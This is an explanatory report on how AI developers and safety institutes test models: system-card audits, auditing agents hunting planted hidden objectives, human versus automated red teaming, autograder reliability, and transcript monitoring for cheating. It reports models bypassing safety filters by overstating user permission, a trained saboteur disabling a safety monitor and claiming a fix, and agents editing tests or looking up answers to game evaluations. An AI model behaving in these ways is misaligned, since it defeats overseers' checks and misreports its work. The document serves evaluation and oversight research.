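Anthropic has moved the audit later in its alignment assessment. The assessment in the Opus 4.5 card of November 2025 began with the audit, followed by studies of flattery and deception. That card also had a section on autonomous follow-up investigations, so software was already doing some of the work that comes after the first scores. The assessment in the Mythos Preview card of April 2026 began with reports from pilot use, followed by the review of training and then the audit.

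In pilot use, a company's staff do their ordinary jobs with an unreleased model. In the weeks before the 5.2 release, for example, Anthropic's engineers used the new models for large software migrations. Work like this is more realistic than an invented scenario and gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested. Some of the evidence is informal, because engineers can report anything strange they notice. But they are busy, and they are likely to notice a deleted file sooner than a misleading sentence in a report.

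An LLM monitor catches some of what staff miss by reviewing records of their use afterwards and flagging suspicious actions, which Anthropic calls offline monitoring. Before the release of Mythos 5.1, monitoring of internal use caught rare cases where the model worked around a safety filter or a faulty permission check, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. The audit also found that the model was too ready to accept claims of permission. The two findings are related but not identical, and each makes the other more believable because the audit used invented conversations and the monitoring covered real work.

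Anthropic's staff and software also review training for reward hacking, which means cheating on a task's scoring. The Mythos Preview card also reports separate tests designed to elicit this behavior. Training records are valuable because a model attempts far more tasks in training than in any evaluation. They can also show where a bad behavior began, so the company can fix the task that caused it. Outsiders rarely see these records, so they have to trust the developer's account.

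The Mythos Preview card also describes an alignment assessment done before staff began using the model inside the company. Testing this early reduces the risk of harm inside the company before release, a risk Apollo Research has stressed. But there are no reports from pilot use at that point, so staff have to rely more on automated tests. Those tests have limits, and pre-release audits have missed severe behaviour that people noticed later.

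Longer testing could ease this problem. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that Dianne Penn, who leads research product management at Anthropic, said the company had tested the 5.2 models for longer and used more kinds of evaluation. The extra time could have gone into more automated runs, more reading or more pilot use, but only the last two would give people more chances to notice something the tests weren't designed to find.

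### Claude's review of its own assessment

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 includes Claude's review of the alignment assessment, an unusual step. The Sonnet 5 card, published a month later, has a section called "Claude's review of this assessment". In these reviews, software judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion, a task people usually do.

A model can help proofread a document of this length because it can read the whole draft at once and compare the summary with the detailed results, which a tired author may not do well. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected the summary of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, which gave the alignment risk as "low" while the detailed section gave it as "very low". Anthropic also had to correct a larger error in the Opus 4.8 card, which described one test as having a limit of a million tokens when the model's budget was unlimited.

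A published review can also help readers if it contains criticism. When a reviewer writes that a claim goes beyond the evidence, the company has to respond or leave the criticism unanswered in public.

However, the review is a weak independent check because its value depends on Claude being honest, which is the conclusion it is supposed to check. If Claude is willing to deceive, it has a reason to approve the assessment anyway. A favourable review is therefore likely whether or not Claude is honest, and is little help in determining which is true.

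Using an earlier Claude as the reviewer would remove the most direct conflict of interest but leave others. Anthropic trains its models with similar data and methods, so they may share blind spots. If the investigator, the judge and the reviewer all consider a certain kind of evasive answer acceptable, none of the three will flag it. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, described that earlier model as "built with and mostly evaluated by Claude".

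Anthropic also chooses what the reviewer sees and what to publish. A reviewer with only the draft can find contradictions in it, but not a worrying transcript that Anthropic left out. Human researchers have had problems with AI analysis even when they had plenty of records, as Greenblatt found at OpenAI.

Anthropic could test the reviewer by putting 20 deliberate mistakes into a copy of the draft, such as a wrong number or a conclusion the results don't support, and counting how many it finds. A model from another company could also review the same material. It would probably make different mistakes than Claude, but it would still see only what Anthropic gave it.

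### Testing another company's models

Anthropic and OpenAI tried a more independent arrangement in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own alignment tests on the other's models. Anthropic ran thousands of simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and its staff then reviewed results by hand. It found that o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models in most respects, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

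Each company chose the tests for the other's model, so neither could hide a bad result about its own model by not looking for it. A rival has a reason to find faults, so Anthropic's praise for o3 is more convincing than OpenAI's would have been. But Anthropic had developed its methods on Claude. A scenario that draws bad behavior from Claude may not suit another model, and a judge developed on Claude's outputs may misread another model's. Staff who read the conversations can sometimes tell whether the model behaved badly or the scenario didn't work.

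The exercise also covered less than an assessment of a company's own model. Anthropic had no reports from OpenAI's staff and no training records, so it could use only the part of its method that works from outside the company. The models were already on sale, so the findings came too late to affect their release.

The closest later cases are comparisons that Anthropic makes alone. In its system cards for Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic uses Petri to compare Claude with other companies' models. Petri is a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025 for running audits like its own. These comparisons are less independent than the 2025 exercise because Anthropic tests its rivals' models itself and reports the results in a document that accompanies its own product. But anyone can run Petri, so a rival that disagrees can repeat the test.

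Before releasing Muse Spark in April 2026, Meta ran PropensityBench, a test that researchers at the University of Maryland and the company Scale AI had developed (University of Maryland, *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*). An outside test stops the developer from choosing questions that suit its model, but the developer still runs the test and decides how to report the score.

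Public tests, which outsiders can most easily repeat, may also be the ones that models most easily recognise. Apollo Research found that a nearly final version of Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had examined. In its April report on the model, Meta (2026) found signs that Muse Spark's behaviour had changed in 3 of 20 evaluations. Most of the affected evaluations came from outside Meta and used publicly available material, which may have helped the model recognise them. According to Meta, none concerned dangerous abilities or the decision to release the model.

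### What the cards leave out

The length of a system card mostly reflects how many tests the company ran, so it is a better guide to the work done by software than to the work done by people. Each automated test adds a description, a chart and a comparison with earlier models, whether it took an afternoon or a year to build, while a decision that senior staff argued over for a week may add one sentence.

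Working hours are the simplest missing detail for companies to report. OpenAI reported more than 9,000 hours of red teaming by over 400 outside testers and experts in its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, an average of about 22 hours each. The total doesn't measure the quality of the work, but readers can compare it with the next model's. If companies also reported the hours staff spend reading transcripts, readers could see whether automation had given staff more time to read or had replaced their reading.

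A system card that gives the number of transcripts staff read should describe how they chose them. "We read 300 transcripts" could mean transcripts that the automated judge had flagged, a random sample, or ones that looked interesting. The card should also report how often readers disagreed with the judge and how those disagreements affected the scores.

A list of outside testers also doesn't show which version of a model each one tested or how much it measured itself. Help Net Security lists UK AISI, METR and Frontier Design as testers of the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. According to Mowshowitz, METR had an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released, so its findings may overstate the released model's ability. METR's statement also repeats some of Anthropic's own measurements, including the result on a set of unpublished research tasks that would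 each take an academic about a month. METR was open about which findings came from Anthropic, but Mowshowitz had the impression that it had not been able to run many tests itself.

Google has disclosed less. After the Gemini 3 release, thezvi complained that the company mentioned external testers without naming them. Without names, outsiders can't ask the testers whether they agree with Google's summary or how long they had the model. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research organisation Simula, compared Anthropic's system cards with OpenAI's and Google's on how far readers can verify them.

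The largest omission from system cards is often the reasoning about results near a threshold. Anthropic would cross its threshold for AI research if its models doubled the pace of its own progress. In the Mythos 5.2 card, it concluded that internal use of the model had not done this. Mowshowitz points to an estimate of 1.88 times, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and to 32 of 100 recalculations that came out at two or more. Software can produce all of those numbers, but people have to decide whether to treat the threshold as uncrossed when there is about a one-in-three chance that it has been crossed.

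The day after the release, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. The filing was based on what the company expected from future models, while the card's conclusion was about the current one, so both statements can be true. But the company's rule covers acceleration that it observes or expects. Someone at Anthropic had to decide which of the two to use in the card and which to use for investors, and a reader could not have predicted that choice from hundreds of pages of test results.

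## Experiments that compare automated and human testers

Companies and institutes already use software to look for problems, mark answers and judge behaviour. Researchers have measured how well it does these jobs, usually by giving it tasks that people have already solved. They have rarely given people and software the same task under the same conditions, and most of the models tested are older than those now on sale.

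### Finding problems that researchers planted

To measure how often an auditor finds a flaw, researchers train or instruct a model to misbehave in a particular way, then ask an auditor who doesn't know the flaw to find it. Marks, trentbrick and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* to test three agents that Anthropic had built to help with its alignment audits.

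One agent builds tests for a behaviour that a researcher names, such as flattery. It designs the test, writes the code, runs it and analyses the results. In 88 per cent of runs, its test correctly distinguished models with the planted behaviour from normal ones. Most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. This agent had the easiest task because the researcher had already specified the behaviour to look for.

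A second agent looks for any worrying behaviour by holding hundreds of conversations with the model at once. Anthropic developed it for its assessment of Claude 4, and it works much like the automated behavioural audit in later system cards. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but with only ten to find, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. The agent saved people the work of talking to the model, but they still had to review many transcripts that might have been worrying and decide which findings were real.

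The third agent investigates one model in depth. It can chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. The researchers gave the agent a model with a secret objective that people had already tried to uncover. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) explains that Anthropic had trained this model to exploit flaws in the software that scores a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so.

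The agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts under realistic conditions. It often settled on an early theory and stopped considering others. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and used software to combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. At least one of four independent agents would succeed about 43 per cent of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), so pooling helped roughly as much as three extra attempts would if somebody could always recognise the right answer.

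*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, reports that three of the four human teams in the original experiment found the objective. That is a much higher rate than the agent's 42 per cent, but with only four teams, the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 20 to 99 per cent. More human attempts are hard to arrange because skilled auditors are scarce and people can't repeat the test once they know the answer. Agents can start afresh each time, which makes them useful for comparing methods. But the researchers also used this test while developing the agent, so it may do worse on an unfamiliar one.

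Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, including secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation, in versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each behaviour in several ways and trained the models not to confess, which gave them 56 models to audit. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each investigation, the agent made ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and another model decided whether any of them was right.

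| Tools available to the agent | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, and transcripts from the auditing tool Petri | 30.9% |
| Conversation, and a method that changes the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Conversation, and software that writes many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Some of the extra tools made the agent perform worse. It sometimes neglected a tool, couldn't tell useful evidence from noise, or failed to form the right theory from good evidence. A person given 50 transcripts might make the same mistakes, but the experiment had no human testers, so it can't show whether an expert would have used the tools better.

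Overall success rates also hide large differences between behaviours. With the Petri transcripts, the agent recognised a model that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using conversation alone. But it recognised a model preoccupied with animal welfare in only 37 runs with the transcripts, compared with 60 using conversation alone. Petri's standard scenarios mostly offer chances to commit serious sabotage, so other behaviours have less opportunity to appear.

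### People and software attacking the same models

The largest direct comparison of human and automated red teaming is *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025). It studied 30 challenges on Crucible, a public website run by the researchers' company, Dreadnode. In a typical challenge, the user tries to trick a language model into revealing a hidden string. Users could type into a chat window or write a program to send their messages. Over 400 days, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts.

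Users who automated at least part of their work solved 69.5 per cent of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6 per cent for those who worked by hand. More than half of the "automated" cases mixed the two methods. Fully automated attempts succeeded 76.9 per cent of the time and mixed ones 63.1 per cent. People probably switched methods most often when they were stuck, so the lower rate for mixed attempts doesn't mean that human involvement made the programs worse.

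Much of the automated tools' advantage came from persistence. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions averaged eight. In one challenge, a program tried to get a model to reveal a secret database table called "concessions". It succeeded on the 614th attempt, when it asked for "confessions" instead. People would rarely continue for that long. In another challenge, a person succeeded on the 12th attempt by asking the model to write the answer to a riddle without giving the riddle.

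The success rates are probably a poor guide to what would happen if an institute assigned the methods itself. Users chose how to work, and those who could write an attack program may also have been more skilled. The researchers also had to infer who had used automation. They classed sessions with ten or fewer messages as manual, so somebody who gave up after five tries counted as a manual failure. For less obvious cases they used two language models as judges, one of which identified 580 automated sessions and the other 881.

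Manual solutions were faster, taking a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 minutes for automated ones. (Mulla and colleagues report a 5.2-fold difference, although these medians imply nearly eightfold.) But few people would write a program for a challenge they could solve by hand in two minutes, so the programs were used on harder challenges. Mulla and colleagues recommend that people find promising attacks and then use software to try variations, as UK AISI's red team already does.

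In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, independent researcher Gaikwad (2026) objects to how some readers interpret comparisons like this one. Studies that find automated attackers better and cheaper measure how thoroughly each attacker searches a list of harms that developers fixed beforehand, so neither method gets credit for finding a harm that isn't on the list. Gaikwad found that English tests of a current open-weight model missed harms that appeared when the prompts were in other languages.

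This is a good reason not to replace human testers based on a benchmark score. It is a weaker argument for any particular group of human testers, because English-speaking specialists working from the same list would miss the same harms. Gaikwad proposes recruiting evaluators who know the places where people will use the model.

### Why a high agreement rate can mislead

The simplest measure of how closely an autograder matches human experts is raw agreement, the share of answers that both marked the same way. It works badly when failures are rare, because a grader that passes every answer will agree with the experts nearly every time.

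Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement (Pₒ) with the agreement expected if both graders kept their overall pass rates but assigned their marks at random (Pₑ):

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The hypothetical graders below each mark 1,000 transcripts that human experts have already checked.

| Grader | Bad transcripts, according to experts | Caught | False alarms | Raw agreement | Kappa |
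|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags anything | 20 | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | 0 |
| Catches half | 20 | 10 | 10 | 98.0% | 0.49 |
| Catches most | 20 | 18 | 12 | 98.6% | 0.71 |
| Works where failures are common | 500 | 490 | 10 | 98.0% | 0.96 |

In the second row, the expert and the grader each flag 2 per cent of transcripts. By chance they would both flag a transcript 0.04 per cent of the time (0.02 × 0.02) and both pass it 96.04 per cent of the time (0.98 × 0.98), so Pₑ is 0.9608. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or 0.49. The grader missed half the bad transcripts, yet a company could truthfully advertise its 98 per cent agreement with the expert.

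In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether answers matched a summary of the expected unsafe answer. On 100 hand-checked examples, it agreed with one human annotator 96 per cent of the time and with another 95 per cent of the time, with kappas of 0.92 and 0.90. The sample included both matching and non-matching answers, and comparing them with a written summary required little interpretation.

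In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a small judge model agreed with the author on safety risk for 72.2 per cent of 54 items. A judge that always gave the most common label would have scored 79.6 per cent. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.14, and the judge didn't match the author's label on any of the 11 items marked as risky. The pilot was small and relied on one person's labels, and the small judge was also one of the models being tested. On another part of the test, a larger, separate judge found 6 of the 7 cases in which a model had broken the rules.

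Kappa falls when failures are rare, even if the grader's skill hasn't changed, so testers shouldn't use kappas from different tests to rank graders. It also gives a missed danger and a false alarm the same weight. For a safety test, the "caught" and "false alarms" columns are more useful because they show how much danger gets through and how much work people will have.

Small checks are also unreliable when failures are rare. If 2 per cent of transcripts are bad, a random sample of 50 has about a 36 per cent chance of containing none. UK AISI usually checks 50 answers per question set. This is reasonable for exams, where models get many questions wrong, but would be a poor way to check a grader that looks for rare sabotage.

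### How closely autograders match experts

Autograders are most reliable on short answers with detailed marking guidance. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen report agreement between UK AISI's autograders and experts as Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance and can treat confusing "correct" with "partially correct" as a smaller error than confusing "correct" with "incorrect". For finished question sets, alpha is typically between 0.75 and 0.90.

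They also check whether a grader is equally strict with every source of answers by comparing, for each source, the share it marks as correct with the share the experts do. An autograder can still rank models if it is slightly harsh on all of them, but not if it favours one. By this measure, they found no sign that autograders favoured their own answers. The finding covers UK AISI's tests up to 2024, and graders may be able to show favouritism more easily when the marking guidance is less precise.

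Longer answers caused more trouble. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes a test in which UK AISI asked models for full laboratory plans, such as how to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide without spreading the change to other plants. An autograder marked each plan ten times against an expert's rubric, and the institute counted a plan as feasible if its median score was at least 5 out of 10. By that standard, 86 per cent of plans from OpenAI's o1-preview were feasible.

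Human experts then marked a small sample of the plans that the autograder had called feasible, and lowered the grade of more than 70 per cent of them. Many of the plans proposed a generic vector, the DNA that carries the new gene into the plant, although the rubric required them to name a specific one. The experts applied that rule strictly, but the autograder often accepted plans that broke it. Experts could fix this by rewriting the rubric or deciding that the name didn't matter, but they would have to do similar work for every new task.

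Pencharz and colleagues warn that an autograder may also fail a good plan that uses a valid method missing from the rubric. UK AISI sent experts only the plans that appeared feasible, so its check couldn't find such mistakes.

RAND, an American research organisation, compared several autograder designs on essays, biology questions and safety tests. The best design used a single rubric and cut the average marking error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with simpler autograders. It matched or beat a small group of human markers at a tiny fraction of the cost. Those markers weren't experts, however, so the result is stronger evidence for replacing non-specialists with software than for replacing biologists.

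Medical research has more figures because doctors often check the automated graders. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found a median raw agreement with experts of 83 per cent across 13 studies and a median kappa of 0.78 across ten. One judge agreed with at least one expert on 83 per cent of items but with the majority of experts on only 51 per cent, so a developer who reported only the first figure would make the judge look far better.

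Experts also disagree with each other. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two independent clinicians who marked the same 50 replies had a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only 0.47, partly because both accepted most replies. All four model judges accepted more replies than the stricter clinician. Adding more model judges might not have helped, because models can be lenient in the same way.

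In UK AISI's laboratory test, a lenient autograder made models look more capable and so more dangerous, which could waste experts' time. But in a test of whether a model's replies are safe, leniency makes the model look safer than it is. Overstating safety is the worse mistake, so it makes sense to spend more human time checking passes in safety tests than in ability tests.

A judge's average agreement with humans can also hide differences between the things it assesses. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judges on replies to users with signs of psychosis. The judges' kappas against the human consensus were 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56, but their kappas on individual criteria, such as whether a reply validated a delusion or failed to refer the user for help, ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. *LLM Judges Inconsistently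 Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a study that the National Research Council Canada carried out for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, found that judges' disagreement varied with both the safety criterion and the category of harm. Validating a judge on one kind of harm is therefore weak evidence that it is reliable on others.

Language adds another difficulty. For *IndicSafe* (2026), 18 bilingual annotators checked GPT-4o's safety judgements on 3,000 outputs in South Asian languages, and the average kappa was 0.64. The paper attributes many of the disagreements to borderline cases, but giving partial credit for near misses raised kappa only to 0.67, so borderline cases can't be the whole explanation.

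In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), government institutes from countries including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the UK had people review responses in their own languages and compare their judgements with a model's. The institutes concluded that a model judge was promising as a baseline, but that people were still needed to judge subtle harms or mixed replies, such as a refusal that goes on to give some of the forbidden information.

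The institutes used two judge models for comparison in their later exercise on AI agents, and still had people validate the results (*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 2026).

Developers could report such checks with little effort. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a developer should state whether it validated its autograder against people or another autograder, how closely the grades agreed, and whether the comparison covered every item or only some. If it made no comparison, it should briefly explain why.

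### Judging behaviour in long transcripts

Graders may have to find one bad action in hours of ordinary work, and some actions are easier to recognise than others. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared model judges with human annotators on whether coding agents had overstepped their limits. Gemini 3 Flash's agreement with the annotators reached a kappa of 0.85 on reading files but only 0.37 on following instructions. The record probably shows clearly whether an agent opened a file, but whether it respected an instruction can depend on what the user meant.

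For damage to the agent's computing environment and excessive use of resources, the kappas were −0.01 and −0.02. The paper correctly explains that these violations were rare, which lowers kappa even when raw agreement is high. The judge's results still aren't reassuring, because a kappa below zero means that the judge and the people flagged the same transcripts less often than they would have by flagging at random. When both flag very few transcripts, a negative kappa usually means they had almost no flags in common.

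Anthropic tested whether a human reader adds anything to an automated audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, but not to hide it, and compared them with two harmless models. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur switched off the monitor's detection functions and reported that it had fixed the problem.

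The researchers ran Petri with the settings they would use before a real release, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 scenario descriptions. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to identify which of the five models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, which would have had a 1 in 32 chance of happening if he had tossed a coin for each model. The automated summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

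The software had usually judged individual transcripts correctly, but it went wrong when combining those judgments. Suppose an audit contains 2,100 transcripts that average 2 out of 10 for bad behaviour, and 20 of them show obvious sabotage and score 9. Those 20 raise the average by less than 0.07, which would be easy to overlook if the harmless models also behaved oddly at times. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

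This experiment supports a simple division of work in which software reads everything and a person reads the worst cases. Part of the person's advantage may be temporary, because software could also report the worst transcripts instead of averages. Treutlein and colleagues say the automated audit would have succeeded alone if the harmless models had behaved as well as the commercial version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The experiment had only one reader, so it can't show how often other auditors would make mistakes.

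The experiment also couldn't show how a person would do without software, because nobody can read 2,100 transcripts in two hours. Bowman relied on the scores to choose what to read, so he might never have read the transcripts of a model whose sabotage always looked like honest mistakes. Treutlein and colleagues expect that catching such a model would require comparing its average performance across many tasks, which their automated auditors have not done well.

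Other evidence on automated judges of behaviour is harder to interpret. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores from Anthropic's tool for measuring particular behaviours correlate strongly with people's labels. This means the tool tends to give higher scores to transcripts that people also score higher, but it could still score every transcript two points too low. That would matter if staff investigated only transcripts above a fixed score.

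Most of these studies treat human labels as correct, so they cannot measure human mistakes. The clinicians' low agreement suggests people are unreliable when the question calls for judgement, and long transcripts probably make this worse because readers get tired or skim. A fairer experiment would hide known misbehaviour in transcripts and give the same transcripts to people, to software, and to people using software, with the same time limit for both groups of people.

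### Planted flaws and real ones

Researchers can calculate a success rate for planted flaws because they know how many there are, but in a real audit nobody knows the total. If Anthropic's red-teaming agent finds seven problems in a new model, it may have missed three others or thirty. UK AISI's test of its cheating monitor has the same limit, because it used cheating that people had already found.

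Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than real ones. In AuditBench, the best tool found the behaviour in more than 80 per cent of runs when Sheshadri and colleagues had planted it with documents describing it. The tool helped much less when they had trained the model on examples of the behaviour, and most of that benefit disappeared when they also trained the model more strongly not to confess. The success rate depended heavily on how they created the flaw, and ordinary training can produce unwanted behaviour in yet other ways, so no single figure from these experiments applies to a new frontier model.

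Auditors in a game also keep looking because they know there is probably something to find. Suppose an auditor catches 90 per cent of flawed models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless ones. In a game where half the models are flawed, nine out of ten flags are right. If only one model in a hundred is flawed, as might be true of a company's releases and test versions, about one flag in twelve is right, and people would have to investigate the other eleven as well.

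The saboteurs in Anthropic's experiment also weren't trained to behave well when they noticed an audit, which a model in real use might do. Anthropic has since worked on making audits more realistic, and in March 2026 it published a way to measure how easily its audit transcripts can be told apart from real use. In May it released a collection of transcripts designed to get past automated monitors, which researchers can use to look for the monitors' blind spots.

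Testers could estimate how many real flaws they are missing by having a human team and an automated tool audit the same model separately. Biologists use a similar method to count fish in a lake. Suppose the human team finds 12 flaws, the automated audit finds 15, and six are on both lists. The human team found six of the automated audit's 15 flaws, or 40 per cent. If its 12 flaws were also 40 per cent of all the flaws in the model, there would be 30 in total, and nine of them would be on neither list.

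The estimate depends on the two teams working independently. If both tend to find the same obvious problems, their findings will overlap more and the estimated total will be too low. A human team that begins with the software's highest-scoring transcripts, as Bowman did, would therefore make the estimate useless. Some people would have to test the model without first seeing the automated results. This takes more time, but it would give a company evidence about its own model instead of one in which it had planted flaws.

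## What reading transcripts reveals that scores miss

In Anthropic's sabotage experiment, reading the worst transcripts revealed what the average scores missed. Ordinary tests of ability have a similar weakness, because a score shows whether a model got the right answer but only the transcript shows how. The score understates a model's ability if it failed because a tool broke or because it refused to try, and overstates it if the model passed by finding the answer online.

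### How evaluators review transcripts

Evaluators rarely have time to read every transcript. The refusal example from Dubois and colleagues used 1,247 transcripts of hacking challenges. At ten minutes each, one person would need about 208 hours, or five working weeks, to read them. The usual solution is for an LLM monitor to read every transcript and for people to check what it flags.

People still have to start by reading some transcripts, because they can't write good instructions for a monitor until they know what the runs look like. Dubois and colleagues suggest choosing some of them deliberately, such as runs that only just passed or failed, runs that hit a token limit, and successes that took suspiciously few steps, which may mean the model found a shortcut.

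Evaluators then write a rubric for what the monitor should look for. The refusal rubric had four categories: the model honestly tries, it refuses at first but makes progress, it avoids the task without saying so, or it refuses throughout. A good rubric includes examples of what counts and what doesn't, and an "other" category so that the monitor can report something nobody expected. The instructions should ask the monitor to cite the messages that support its verdict, because monitors sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. They should also state clearly that the monitor's job is to grade the run, since some monitors started doing the task themselves.

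Next, the monitor reads every transcript, and people check the runs it flags. CAISI, the American centre, found it useful to start with an "overzealous" monitor, such as one that flagged every internet search, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. Staff can dismiss false alarms, but they won't see cases the monitor misses. They then revise the rubric to reduce the false alarms.

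That revision can make the monitor miss more cheating. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 runs, and the first monitor flags 300 runs, including 95 of the cheating ones. Checking all 300 at ten minutes each takes staff 50 hours. A stricter rubric flags 110 runs, including 85 of the cheating ones. Checking those takes only about 18 hours, but the monitor misses ten more cheating runs.

Better information can reduce false alarms without this loss. CAISI's monitors often misjudged successful hacking runs until staff gave them the intended solution to each puzzle. The monitors also had trouble telling whether a model had passed, so staff gave them the score too. Comparing several monitors also helped, because cases where they disagreed often pointed to an unclear rule.

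Evaluators estimate how much a monitor misses by testing it on cases that people have already found. If it catches 34 of 40 known cases, it seems to catch about 85 per cent, so if it finds 85 cheating runs, there would be about 100 in total. With only 40 known cases, however, the true total could plausibly be from about 90 to 121. It could be even higher, because people probably noticed the most obvious cases first. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend that people also read some of the transcripts that the monitor did not flag, ideally without knowing its verdict.

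Evaluators also need to test the monitor on transcripts they did not use to improve it, for the same reason they keep some test items out of prompt tuning. For *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), researchers developed their monitors on transcripts that people had graded and on others with planted violations, then stopped changing the monitors and compared them with human judgements on a separate set.

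A monitor can do well on such a test and still miss behaviour that its rubric leaves out. The refusal monitor gave the same label as a researcher on 99 per cent of the validation samples. But when the team looked through the results, it noticed that some models had given up by claiming that the task was unsolvable, and it had to widen its definition of avoiding a task.

Long transcripts are harder for both people and monitors to review. Dubois and colleagues list how length affects a monitor's reliability as an open question. *Transect* (2026) describes a tool that summarizes what the model did in a very long run and links to the matching places in the transcript. A reviewer can use the links to check any claim in the summary within minutes. Finding something the summary omits is much harder, because the reviewer would have to read the full transcript.

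### Cheating in the American centre's tests

In late 2025 CAISI searched its records of past evaluations for cheating. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators built it. Because the definition depends on the evaluators' intention and not the model's, a model can cheat without breaking a written rule, and CAISI didn't have to decide whether the model "knew" it was doing something wrong.

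Hamin and Edelman distinguish two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the model gets information that gives away the answer, for example by searching the web for a published walkthrough of a hacking puzzle. In grader gaming, the model satisfies the scoring software without doing the real task, for example by switching off a failing check in a program instead of repairing the bug.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a review tool, built with Inspect, in which three different models read each transcript along with a rubric for that test, the score and the intended solution. Each model gave a confidence from 1 to 10, a reason and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5. People then checked every case of successful cheating the tool found, though it may have missed others.

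The tool found successful solution contamination in 0.3 per cent of the Cybench records. On SWE-bench Verified, in which models repair real bugs in published software, it found contamination in 0.1 per cent and grader gaming in 0.2 per cent. On the centre's private version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether models can exploit known security flaws, it found grader gaming in 4.8 per cent.

These averages make the problem look more evenly spread than it was. CAISI ran five models on 498 SWE-bench tasks, and all five cases of grader gaming came from one model, OpenAI's o4-mini. Those cases were 1 per cent of its runs, enough to raise its score by one percentage point. That could change which of two closely matched models scores higher.

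The CVE-Bench cases were mostly caused by faults in the test. Several models found loopholes in the same few tasks. In one, GPT-4o was supposed to use a particular flaw to make a server hang, but it sent endless random data until the server stopped responding, and the scoring software counted this as a success. Evaluators who read such a transcript can see which task to repair. From the score alone, they would have credited the model with a skill it hadn't shown.

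Failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. Every model that CAISI checked tried to guess the hidden string on at least one Cybench task, and some did so in most of their runs, but no guess succeeded. Models also edited the tests that would judge their code, but this had no effect because the scoring software restores those tests first. These failed attempts don't affect the scores, but they show how models behave when they get stuck, which matters to anyone who plans to use them without supervision.

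CAISI's low rates probably don't apply to newer models. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, July 2026) reports an audit by Dreadnode, the company that runs the Crucible challenges. Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited each of the 1,518 runs individually. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating, so cheating accounted for 37.1 per cent of the passes.

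Part of the difference from CAISI's 0.3 per cent arises because Kouremetis gives cheating as a share of passes, while CAISI gives it as a share of all records. Successful cheating in Dreadnode's ordinary runs works out at about 15 per cent of all runs, still roughly 50 times CAISI's figure. Newer models, different tasks and a closer search could all have contributed to the remaining difference. Dreadnode also sells software for AI security work, so it has some interest in showing that the problem is serious.

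### What evaluators can change

CAISI also learned from reading the transcripts that some of its instructions were unclear. It had not told models that they couldn't look up Cybench solutions online. On CVE-Bench, it had forbidden them to look up any additional information, although staff thought it reasonable to download the software under test and inspect it, as a human researcher would. CAISI rewrote the rules, which also reduced the monitors' false alarms.

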